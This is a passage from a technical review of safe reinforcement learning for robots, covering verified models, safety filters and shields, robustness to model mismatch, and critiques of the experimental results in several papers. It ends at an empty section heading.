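The verified property can leave out a harm that matters. If the robot carries a tray of glasses, braking at 2 m/s² may tip them over, and the filter brakes that hard whenever the robot has no distance to spare. The robot then satisfies "the distance to the wall never falls below zero" and still does damage. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this omission, because the proof is correct.

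The model can also be wrong about the robot. For example, it may assume full braking force when the robot's brakes are worn, and training the policy does not correct that error.

A monitor can be correct but too slow. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, save memory by computing each action's risk while the robot is on its way to its next decision, instead of storing a table for all states. They can't give an upper limit on the computing time, so they recommend the method only where the robot can wait for the result. A robot moving at 1 m/s towards a wall 30 cm away can't wait even one control period. ModelPlex avoids this problem because the formula it produces is short.

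Designers sometimes give up the premise about executed actions on purpose, unlike the other premises. They train with a filter and then deploy the policy alone, hoping it has learned to act safely without the filter. They may have good reasons, since a filter takes computing time and needs measurements that the finished robot may not have. But the proof then no longer covers what the robot does, even if the model is perfect and every sensor works.

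### What a policy learns behind a filter

Suppose two policies differ only when the robot is 38 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, where one proposes accelerating and the other proposes braking. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, both policies earn the same return, so training does not favor either one. Without the filter, the first policy makes the robot accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 27.5 cm from the wall but needs 30.25 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.33 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

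The difference can be much larger over a whole run. For example, suppose a policy proposes full acceleration in every state. With the filter, a robot that starts 1 m from the wall accelerates for four decisions, reaches 1.4 m/s, brakes for seven and comes to rest on the plate, 3 cm from the wall. Its return is 3.5, which is more than the 3.1 for coasting and then braking. All the braking comes from the filter. Without it, the same policy drives the robot into the wall at 1.73 m/s, and the return is −48.

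Masking causes a similar problem in a different way. The policy never takes a masked action, so the action's score receives no training signal in that state. Suppose again that the scores at 0.38 m start at 2 for accelerating, 1 for coasting and 0 for braking, and that each state has its own scores. Training with accelerating masked continues until the robot coasts on 95% of its visits. By then the score for coasting has risen to 1.97 and the score for braking has fallen to −0.97, but the score for accelerating is still 2. If the designer now removes the mask, the robot accelerates on 49% of its visits.

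A network that shares weights between states would also change the score for accelerating at 0.38 m, but not necessarily in the right direction. Accelerating is useful at 1 m, and learning this may raise its score at 0.38 m as well. With Q-learning, the untrained value of 9 for accelerating in the earlier example would also remain, and the robot would accelerate every time without the mask.

If the designer penalizes each correction, a policy with the highest possible return triggers no corrections in the states it reaches. But training only comes close to the highest return. Suppose that at its eighth decision, 30 cm from the wall, a policy proposes coasting in 2% of runs and receives a penalty of 1 each time. This lowers its expected return by only 0.01, so training may well end before the policy stops proposing it. These proposals are harmless while the filter is in place, but without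 the filter the robot hits the wall in 2% of its runs.

### Fulton and Platzer's theorem

Fulton and Platzer state precisely what a proof about the model does guarantee for a learning robot. Their algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, repeats four steps:

1. The model monitor checks whether the robot's last movement fits the model.
2. If it does, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
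3. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer says which ones are safe.
4. The robot executes the action, and the learner updates its policy from the result.

The theorem guarantees that every state the robot reaches while learning satisfies *safe* if three conditions hold: init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe has been proved, the robot starts in a state that satisfies *init*, and the model is accurate for the environment. This follows because each choice and the movement after it make up one round of the verified loop, and the proof covers any number of rounds. The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions or updates its policy, so it applies to any learning algorithm.

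Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to an extracted policy, meaning one the robot uses after training has ended, only if the designer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. The fallback has to take over when the learned table or network outputs a forbidden action, which may happen in states that rarely or never came up in training.

The experiment tested the algorithm on a simulated car that follows another car. The learner used Q-learning with a table of discrete states and could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. Each trained policy was then run from 12,848 starting states, which excluded any from which even full braking would end in a crash. A run counted as "fell behind" if the car braked so often that it lost the car in front, and as "steady" if it neither crashed nor fell behind.

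| Training | Steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| With monitors | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| With monitors | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,000 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100,000 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The policies trained with monitors never crashed, while those trained with ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 80% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer also report no unsafe states during training, as the theorem predicts. Even the policies with the least training had no crashes, so the verified restrictions probably did more to prevent them than anything the learner had learned.

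However, the safe policies were poor car-following controllers, losing the lead car from 96–98% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that their method lost the lead car in significantly fewer cases than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows the reverse, with 12,559 cases for their method and 2,162 for Q-learning after 1,000 steps. They are right that their method produced more steady runs, three to seven times as many, but these never exceeded 3.7% of the total.

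The ordinary learner also fell behind from 96–98% of the starting states from which it did not crash. The monitors therefore replaced crashes with falling behind, but there is little sign that they taught the car to follow better. This fits the verified model, which permits a car to increase the gap forever. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary and used a very simple learner, so a better one might do much more with the same permitted actions. They also tested a car whose position sometimes jumped in ways the model did not include, which violates the theorem's condition that the model be accurate.

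### Does a permanent filter cost performance?

If safety depends on the filter, the obvious solution is to keep it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that this need not limit how well the robot can perform, a common worry among researchers, provided that the filter is as permissive as possible.

They start from a task in which the robot should earn the highest expected return while its probability of ever entering a failure state is exactly zero. Among all controlled-invariant sets without failure states, they take the largest. A perfect filter φ takes a state s in this set and a proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) with two properties:

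- The returned action always keeps the robot in the set.
- If the proposed action already does so, the filter returns it unchanged.

The stopping-distance test does this for the modelled robot at the wall. Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, which gives them what they call the filtered MDP:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

In this MDP, choosing to accelerate at 0.38 m has the same effect and reward as braking, so the learning algorithm needs no information about the filter.

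The theorem has three parts. First, the robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever algorithm trains it. Second, an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve. This third guarantee holds only if the robot keeps using the same filter after training.

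With a perfect filter, the best return in the filtered MDP equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so a safe policy earns the same return with or without it. It can't be higher because, whatever a policy proposes, the actions that the robot executes are those of some safe policy.

This also explains why the policy that always accelerates was not a failure of training. It is a good policy in the filtered MDP, and the theorem applies to it only when it runs with its filter.

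A safe but overly cautious filter can greatly reduce the return. If the filter keeps the robot 15 cm farther from the wall than it needs to stop, the robot can never reach the plate, which covers only the last 10 cm before the wall, so the highest possible return is zero however long the robot trains. In practice, over-approximated models, coarse grids and rounded numbers all make filters more cautious than necessary.

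The theorem also concerns only the end of training, not how long the robot takes to reach it. The part about convergence helps only if the algorithm already has a convergence guarantee, and algorithms that train large neural networks often don't.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of test environments for safe learning. In one task, the robot drives to a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it drives along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. Computing the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six observed quantities, and the robot has more than 40, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy. They then built two filters from these networks.

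One filter relies on the network's estimate of whether an action is safe. Errors in that estimate led to some violations, though fewer than with the two unfiltered methods. The other filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot stops safely within a fixed time. With this filter, the robot never violated the safety property in either task across five training runs. On both tasks, the filtered robots received at least as much reward as an ordinary learner and one trained with a limit on expected costs. On the circle task, the robot with the simulating filter also learned faster and received clearly more reward.

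These results support the theorem but do not quite test it, because neither filter is known to be perfect. The simulating filter rejects some safe actions if its fallback policy is not the best one. It also had an advantage it would lack on a physical robot, because the robot it protected was simulated.

### Training with the filter and then removing it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses a filter during training, adds a reward that teaches the policy to avoid needing corrections, and then deploys the policy without the filter. It focuses mainly on humanoid robots, which have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state.

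Their filter is the projection onto a control barrier condition. The added reward has two parts:

r = min(∇h · v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|² / σ²) − 1

Here h is the barrier function, v is the velocity the policy proposes, v_safe is the velocity the filter outputs, and α and σ are positive constants. The first part is zero if v satisfies the condition and negative otherwise. The second part is zero if the filter makes no correction and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

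Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, h is the distance to the wall, α is 2 per second and σ is 0.5 m/s. At 0.38 m from the wall, the condition allows a speed of up to 0.76 m/s. If the policy proposes 1 m/s, the two parts of the added reward are −0.24 and −0.21. Yang and colleagues multiply their sum by 100 in their navigation test, so the robot would lose 45 points for this proposal. A collision deducts only 1 point, and the robot can earn up to 20 points per decision for moving towards its goal. The added reward is therefore very strong compared with the rest of the reward.

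Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies on a simulated point robot in a square with randomly placed obstacles. They ran the policies in 1,000 random environments and counted how often the robot reached its goal. The policy sets the robot's velocity directly.

| Training | With filter after training | Without filter after training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and added reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
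| Added reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did almost perfectly until Yang and colleagues removed the filter. It then did worse than a policy that had never had one. The example at 0.38 m predicts this result, because nothing in the training discouraged the policy from relying on corrections.

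With the added reward, the policy keeps most of its success when the filter is removed. But nearly all of this comes from the reward alone, since 92.7% and 91.9% differ by only 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Training with the filter made more difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's velocity. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of environments without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the reward. The filter also prevented violations during training.

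The most relevant comparison for safety is between the success rates with and without the filter, 99.0% and 92.7%. Yang and colleagues define a failure as a collision with an obstacle or wall, so removing the filter raised the collision rate from about 1% to about 7%. A 7% rate may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into soft obstacles, but it is far from what a proof is supposed to provide.

Their theorem does not cover this step. It is about the filter during training, and answers the question of whether a barrier condition for continuous time still works in a simulator that moves in steps of length Δt. For a robot whose velocity the controller can set directly, and which stays within a bounded region, they prove that after k steps

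h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the value at the start and μ limits the error from treating h as a straight line during one step. The last term means that h can fall slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the steps become shorter. The theorem covers neither the policy without its filter nor the full motion of a walking robot.

The tests on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid are impressive all the same. Without a filter, the robot walked around obstacles that it located with a camera, even when its operator's commands would have sent it into them. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors and steps 14 cm high that the team had built from wooden pallets. Indoors, it climbed up and down steps 30 cm high, while a robot with ordinary training caught its feet on them and stumbled.

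Stair climbing shows why a designer might want to do without the filter. In simulation, the program has the position of the next step and can compute its distance from the foot. The physical robot climbed using its body's sensors, without seeing the stairs, so it could not have computed this distance to run the filter. The policy had to learn to lift the robot's feet using other information.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each physical test, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the results. The barrier's effect on stair climbing is also hard to isolate, because the rewards for that task changed how high the robot should lift its feet and penalized force at the moving foot. The property concerns only the foot and the next step, so a robot can satisfy it and still fall over.

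### Does training with a filter make the policy safer or less safe?

Given the 38.7%, training with a filter may leave a policy worse than training without one. Könighofer and colleagues studied this directly in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, using deep Q-learning and a shield that blocked actions whose risk within a limited number of steps was too high. They were concerned that a blocked action could look like a good alternative because it never earns a negative reward.

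Könighofer and colleagues tried to correct this with an "informed" shield, which lowers the learned value of every action it blocks. Learners with shields performed better during training in all cases. But in most experiments, once the shield was removed, their final policies behaved less safely than policies trained without one, even when the shield was informed. They conclude that a robot trained with a shield still needs it after training.

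The reason the informed shields failed is less obvious. One possible reason is that a shield keeps the player out of dangerous situations, as well as blocking dangerous actions. Once the shield is removed, one mistake may put the player in a position it never saw in training, whereas a player trained without a shield has often had to escape from such positions.

The result does not hold everywhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes tests in which the robot cannot observe the complete state. In one test, the researchers switched off the shield after 1,000 episodes, and the robot still did better than one that never had a shield. They explain that rewards were rare in this task and the shield had helped the robot find them. Removing the shield gradually worked even better and led to considerably fewer violations than learning without a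 shield, though some still occurred.

These findings are compatible if a shield affects learning in two ways. It leads the robot to successful behaviour sooner, which remains useful after the shield is removed. It also hides the consequences of dangerous actions from the robot, which then becomes harmful. Which effect is larger probably depends on how rare the rewards are and how often the finished policy comes close to danger. In either case, the policy is not guaranteed to be safe without the shield.

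Designers could also do the reverse and add a shield only after training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares this with using the shield from the start. The researchers trained policies without a shield and penalized violations by 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. Larger penalties made the policies safer but did not guarantee safety. Once a shield was added, these policies performed worse than those that had trained with it. A policy trained without a shield may depend on actions that the shield forbids, so the shield's corrections disrupt the behavior it learned. If a policy has learned to brake at the last moment before the wall, for instance, the filter would have to intervene on every run.

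The best-supported choice is therefore to use the same filter during and after training, as Oh and colleagues also recommend. However, their theorem applies only if the filter reduces the probability of failure to zero.

### Small risks add up

On a slippery floor, a shield that forbids every risk may block almost every action, so designers use the probabilistic shields described earlier. In Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, a simulated robot had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Robots with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned quickly and fell into the lava only a few times. A robot without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

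Because the threshold applies to single actions, the risk adds up over a run. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of causing an accident, then over 100 decisions, which take the robot at the wall ten seconds, the probability of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Könighofer and colleagues note that if a robot runs indefinitely, the probability of a violation is often one. This is partly why they look only a limited number of steps ahead.

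The designer could divide the acceptable risk among the decisions. If each of the 100 decisions carries at most a 0.01% risk, the risk for the whole run stays below 1%. But this requires knowing how many decisions a run will have. The limit would also forbid an action with a 0.5% risk, even if the rest of the run were completely safe.

A better shield would directly limit the risk of the whole run without interfering with any policy that already respects the limit. Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can do both in general. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state model in which the two requirements conflict.

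For example, a lift might take a robot to the left or right corridor with equal probability. In either corridor, the robot can take a slow route without risk or a shortcut with a 2% chance of hitting someone. The risk limit for the whole run is 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the left corridor has a total risk of exactly 1%, and so does one that takes it only in the right. A policy that takes it in both has a total risk of 2%.

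When the robot is about to take the left shortcut, the shield can't determine what the policy would have done in the right corridor, because the robot isn't there. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a policy that stays within the limit. If it permits the left shortcut and, for the same reason, the right one, the total risk can reach 2%. A limit of zero removes this conflict because no acceptable policy uses either shortcut.

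This is a serious obstacle to extending the result of Oh and colleagues. Their perfect filter prevents all failures without changing any safe policy, but such a filter may not exist when some risk is acceptable.

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of what the designer wants:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have chosen the safest actions wherever the robot did not go. It permits both shortcuts, so it never interferes with an acceptable policy but can exceed the limit.
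- A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous actions elsewhere. It blocks both shortcuts, which keeps the risk within the limit but also stops acceptable policies.
- A saturated shield permits as much as it can without exceeding the limit. For example, it may permit the left shortcut and block the right one. Permitting anything more would make it unsafe.

A saturated shield always exists, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one gradually, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adding choices from records of the robot's behaviour, one at a time. After each addition, they compute the highest accident probability that any permitted policy could have, and undo the addition if that probability exceeds the limit. The order matters because once the shield permits the left shortcut, it can't permit the right one.

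The robot can also build the shield while it works, but it must update the shield only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run, a robot in the left corridor could get approval for the left shortcut, and in another run a robot starting with the same shield could get approval for the right one. Each updated shield would be safe, but the procedure as a whole would again allow a 2% risk.

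Heck and colleagues compared this online shield with a classical one, which allows no avoidable risk, and with one that limits the added risk of each action. The table gives some of their results for an agent that maximizes reward and ignores safety. Each cell for the last two shields shows the probability of an accident and then the share of the agent's choices the shield allowed.

| Task and whole-run limit | Classical shield: choices allowed | Per-action shield | Online shield |
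|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 77% | 47.9%; all | 4.7%; 84% |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 21% | 24.0%; all | 16.0%; 54% |
| Large drone delivery, 20% | 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

The per-action shield was hard to adjust. In the corridor it was as strict as the classical shield, and in power management it blocked nothing, although the accident probability was almost ten times the limit. It did better than the online shield on the large drone task, but a designer would have had no guarantee of this beforehand. The online shield kept the accident probability within the limit in each of these tasks and usually allowed much more than the classical shield. It used less than 500 MB of additional memory and handled at least 700 checks per second, which would be fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

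The largest of these models has about 87,000 states, far fewer than the 432 million for a robot in a 10 m by 10 m room. Like other probabilistic shields, these depend on the model's probabilities being right.

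## What happens when the real world differs from the verified model?

Suppose the floor in front of the wall is wet, so the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in its verified model. It starts 1 m from the wall at 1 m/s and coasts for as long as its filter permits. After seven decisions it is 30 cm away and brakes as hard as it can. According to the model it will stop after 25 cm, but on the wet floor it needs 50 cm. It hits the wall at 0.63 m/s, even though the filter permitted every action and the proof contains no mistake.

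### Errors that show in the motion and errors that don't

Weak brakes are an example of a wrong parameter. A model can also leave out a delay, a sensor error or an object, and the safety property can leave out a harm. Each of these spoils the same run in its own way:

| Error | Result | Does the measured motion contradict the model beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes manage only 1 m/s² | Hits the wall at 0.63 m/s | Yes, after 0.1 s of braking |
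| Commands take effect 0.1 s late | Hits the wall at 0.45 m/s | Yes, 0.1 s after the command to brake |
| Distance readings are 6 cm too long | Hits the wall at 0.45 m/s | No |
| A box 20 cm deep stands against the wall, below the sensor's view | Hits the box at 0.77 m/s | No |
| The robot carries glasses that tip over under full braking | Stops in time, breaks the glasses | No |

A model monitor compares successive measurements with the equations of motion, so it can detect only errors that affect how the measurements change over time. If every reading is 6 cm too long, the readings for a coasting robot still fall by 10 cm per decision, as the model predicts. The box isn't part of the model, and the robot with the glasses moves exactly as intended. These errors need other remedies, such as a second sensor or a person who rereads the safety property. Most research on mismatch is about wrong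 parameters and random disturbances, which do affect the robot's motion.

Even then, the warning can come too late. On the wet floor, the monitor first detects a mismatch after 0.1 s of braking, when the robot's speed is 0.9 m/s instead of the predicted 0.8 m/s. By then the robot is 20.5 cm from the wall and needs 40.5 cm to stop. Nothing could have revealed the problem earlier in this run, because the robot had been coasting without using its brakes.

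### Planning for the worst case

The most direct response is to prove the safety property for a range of values. If the model allows any braking power from 1 to 2 m/s², the filter has to assume 1 m/s² at every check. The robot then stops in time on the wet floor, but it must also start braking earlier on a dry one. For a robot that only coasts or brakes, the cost on a dry floor is as follows:

| Weakest braking in the model | Coasting at 1 m/s permitted from | Decisions until it stops on the plate | Return |
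|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.35 m | 12 | 3.1 |
| 1 m/s² (wet floor) | 0.60 m | 13 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 m/s² (icy floor) | 1.10 m | 18 | 1.7 |

Allowing for a wet floor removes one decision, which most designers would accept, but allowing for ice removes six. Several allowances together can restrict the robot much more than each one alone. A robot that wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² needs 0.41 m of free space on a dry floor and 0.71 m on a wet one. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards it at 1 m/s, the robot needs 1.06 m on the dry floor and 1.91 m on the wet one, because it takes longer to stop on the wet floor and the person keeps walking in the meantime.

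A robot verified with a model that allows for icy floors drives on every floor as if it were icy. The other methods use measurements to permit some of the actions that such a broad model rules out.

### What to do after the monitor reports a mismatch

Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, lets the robot choose any action once the model monitor detects a mismatch. They tested this by repeating their car-following simulation with a disturbance. With a probability of 5%, the simulator moved the car 2 units closer to the car in front, which the verified model does not allow. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the algorithm's policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states, respectively. Policies trained with ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time.

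These figures probably make the method look more robust than it is. As in the undisturbed test, the car fell so far behind that it lost the lead car when started from 96–98% of the states. At that distance, a jump of 2 units poses no danger. Of the runs in which the car did not fall behind, 1–2% ended in a crash.

Fulton and Platzer also tried to guide the learner during a mismatch by rewarding it for getting closer to states that the model describes. With this reward, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34 at a disturbance rate of 50%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 3 to 2 at 5%. These differences are small and could be due to chance, since there is only one count for each setting.

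The reward suits this kind of disturbance because the model is correct again as soon as the jump is over, whereas on a wet floor the model is wrong every time the robot brakes. Letting the learner choose any action is also a poor rule on a wet floor, because it might accelerate. Full braking is still the best action there, although the proof no longer covers it. If a designer knows an action that helps under every plausible error, it seems better to keep that action as a fallback, as ModelPlex does.

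### Keeping several models until the robot can tell them apart

A robot can start with several models instead of relying on one. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer use a list of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The robot may take an action only if it is safe in every model on the list. After each movement, the algorithm deletes the models that the measurements contradict, so the robot can choose from more actions as it learns which model is right.

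Suppose the list contains three models, for dry, wet and icy floors, with braking powers of 2, 1 and 0.5 m/s². At 1 m from the wall and 1 m/s, the robot must brake at once under the icy model. A tenth of a second later, its speed is 0.8 m/s on a dry floor, 0.9 on a wet one and 0.95 on ice, so one measurement is enough to identify the floor. If the floor is dry, the robot can now follow the least restrictive model and stop on the plate after 14 decisions, compared with 18 under a single model that always allows for ice.

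If the same robot starts 2 m from the wall, all three models permit coasting, which doesn't test the brakes. Fulton and Platzer therefore also describe an active version of the algorithm. With a probability that the designer sets, it chooses a safe action for which the models predict different results, such as braking briefly. They prove that if every state offers a safe action that distinguishes a wrong model from the right one, the algorithm eventually deletes the wrong one with probability 1.

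The safety theorem has two main conditions. At least one model on the list must be accurate, and every state the robot reaches must offer an action that is safe in all remaining models. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the brakes manage 0.8 m/s², the speed after the test is 0.92 m/s, which none of the three models predicts, so the algorithm deletes them all, including the icy model, which would have kept this robot safe. With an empty list, every action counts as "safe in all remaining models", so the published algorithm would permit any action. A single faulty speed reading could also make the algorithm delete the right model. A designer can reduce both risks by giving each candidate model a range of braking powers and sensor errors, but the algorithm then takes longer to tell the models apart.

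Writing many models and proving them safe by hand would take a lot of work. Fulton and Platzer automate part of it with programs that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, adjusts the controller's safety tests to match and repairs the proof. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and requires the robot to stay clear of the whole circle. A third needs no initial model, and instead searches for simple linear equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and proves it safe for those equations.

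They tested the method on car following with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the learner with several models never crashed, while Justified Speculative Control, with its single model, crashed 204 times and earned less reward. The test suits the method, though, because one of its candidate models always had the right form. The simulation also used a coarser, discretized version of the models and monitors translated into Python by hand, so the proof does not cover the program that ran.

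In another test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. The algorithm restored the full list of models at the start of each part of the test. A model that was wrong in the corridor may be right in the kitchen, so a robot that drives from room to room needs a similar reset.

### Estimating probabilities from data

A list works if the designer can name the possibilities, but an unknown probability, such as how often the robot slides, could have infinitely many values. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate an interval for each probability and build a shield that is safe for every value in those intervals. They calculate the shield as a game in which the opponent picks the most dangerous values the intervals allow.

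The earlier slippery-floor example shows the effect of more data. Suppose the robot slides in 10% of test periods, and the designer permits an action if its risk is at most 1%. For coasting at 38 cm and 1 m/s, a shield that trusts the 10% calculates a risk of 0.13%. A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval:

| Test periods | Slides | 95% interval for the probability of sliding | Highest possible risk of coasting |
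|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3–44.5% | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9–17.6% | 1.07% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2–12.0% | 0.26% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4–10.6% | 0.16% |

With 100 test periods or fewer, the robust shield forbids coasting here. With 1,000 or more, it permits it.

Such estimates are called probably approximately correct (PAC). "Approximately" refers to the width of the interval, and "probably" to the chance that the interval contains the true value. The shield's guarantee holds only if every interval contains its true value. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence overall, each interval needs a confidence of 99.995%, which makes it wider than those in the table. The 95% applies to data sets, not to the robot's runs, so up to one data set in twenty may be misleading, and a shield built from such a data set has no guarantee.

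Events that never occurred in the data are a particular problem. If the robot does not slide in 100 test periods, the true probability of sliding could still be 3.6%. No amount of data can show that the probability is zero, so a designer who doesn't know which transitions are possible has to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The shield limits the risk of a whole run. This was difficult in the lift example because a shield in the left corridor has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the robot a risk budget, which the policy has to divide between the corridors before the lift moves. If the limit is 1% and left and right are equally likely, the policy can assign 2% to the left corridor and nothing to the right, so the robot may take the shortcut only on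 the left. The shield checks that the average of the assigned budgets does not exceed the current budget.

Uncertainty about the lift makes this division stricter. If the lift went left in 50 of 100 recorded trips, the true probability could be as high as 60%, and always taking the left shortcut could carry a 1.2% risk. The shield would then let the robot take the shortcut on about 83% of its visits to that corridor. With 10,000 recorded trips, half of them to the left, that share rises to 98%.

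The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields kept to the required safety probability, while shields based on simple estimates often failed when they had little data. Sometimes there were too few samples for any policy to meet the requirement under the worst-case probabilities, so the researchers could not build a robust shield. With more data, the reward approached that of a shield built with the true probabilities. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes per trained policy, so the safety claim rests mainly on the proof.

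Collecting such data on a physical robot would be hard. The wall game has 606 states and two actions, so collecting 20,000 samples of each combination would take 24 million samples. At ten decisions a second, that is 28 days of driving, and some samples require the robot to coast at full speed 20 cm from the wall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But the intervals then describe the simulator, so if the simulated floor is always dry, the shield will not account for a wet one, no matter how many samples it is built on.

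### Learning how the robot moves

For continuous motion, a program can learn the equations of motion and estimate how wrong they may be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows with distance from earlier data. Before the robot acts, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then followed a simple backup controller for a series of steps. For each moment, the shield computes a region that should contain the robot with very high probability. It accepts the action if no region touches an obstacle and the last region lies within a set of states that the robot never leaves under the backup controller. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

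In the wall example, this is the stopping-distance test with a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the model predicts braking of 2 m/s² and the designer accepts a risk of one in 100,000 per decision, which corresponds to 4.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s², the shield must allow for braking as weak as 0.72 m/s², so it permits coasting at 1 m/s only when the robot is at least 0.79 m from the wall. This minimum distance falls to 0.42 m when the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s² and to 0.36 m when it is 0.02 m/s², close to the 0.35 m required when the braking is known exactly.

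The model's uncertainty estimate accounts for states the robot hasn't visited, but not for conditions missing from the state, such as a wet floor. After a thousand stops on a dry floor, the predicted uncertainty for braking is small. A puddle doesn't change the distance or speed used in the prediction, so the shield still relies on a prediction of strong braking. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the model's error estimates are correct. It also assumes that the motion changes smoothly, that prediction errors are roughly normally distributed, and that the designer already has the backup controller and its safe set.

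Finding that set is easy for a robot on wheels, because it can stand still, but much harder for a robot that has to balance. In the test with a simulated hopping robot, the shield replaced every action. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright, but its learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its safe set.

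The other nine tasks were simpler, such as balancing a pole on a cart or steering around an obstacle. At the end of training, the shielded robot was safe in every test run on all ten tasks. The table compares average returns on four of the tasks for this robot, for a shield given the exact equations of motion, and for constrained policy optimization, which limits only the expected cost. The percentages are the shares of safe runs.

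| Task | Learned model | Exact model | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a moving cart | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Car climbing a hill | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

Learning the model did not reduce reward much except on the moving cart, where both shields also did far worse than the method that allowed a few accidents. The 100% figure applies only to the end of training, because the robot violated the safety property early on, before the error estimates were reliable. The guarantee is also weaker than the results. For the hopping robot, a risk of 0.01% per decision adds up to 10% over 1,000 decisions, so the guaranteed probability of safety is only 90%.

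*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a backup controller. It starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and trains several neural networks to predict the robot's motion. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is unreliable. The method then uses the predictions to train a filter to keep the robot away from both failures and regions of disagreement. If the recorded data include only slow driving, the robot would have to drive slowly at first. As it collects data near the edge of the reliable region, that region grows and the next filter restricts the robot less.

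On a pole-and-cart task and a simulated walking robot, this method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods, without losing performance. It did not eliminate failures, and Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over only to the extent that the learned model is accurate. If several networks are all trained on the same dry floor, their estimates of braking power can agree and still be wrong for a wet floor.

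### How much experience does a guarantee need?

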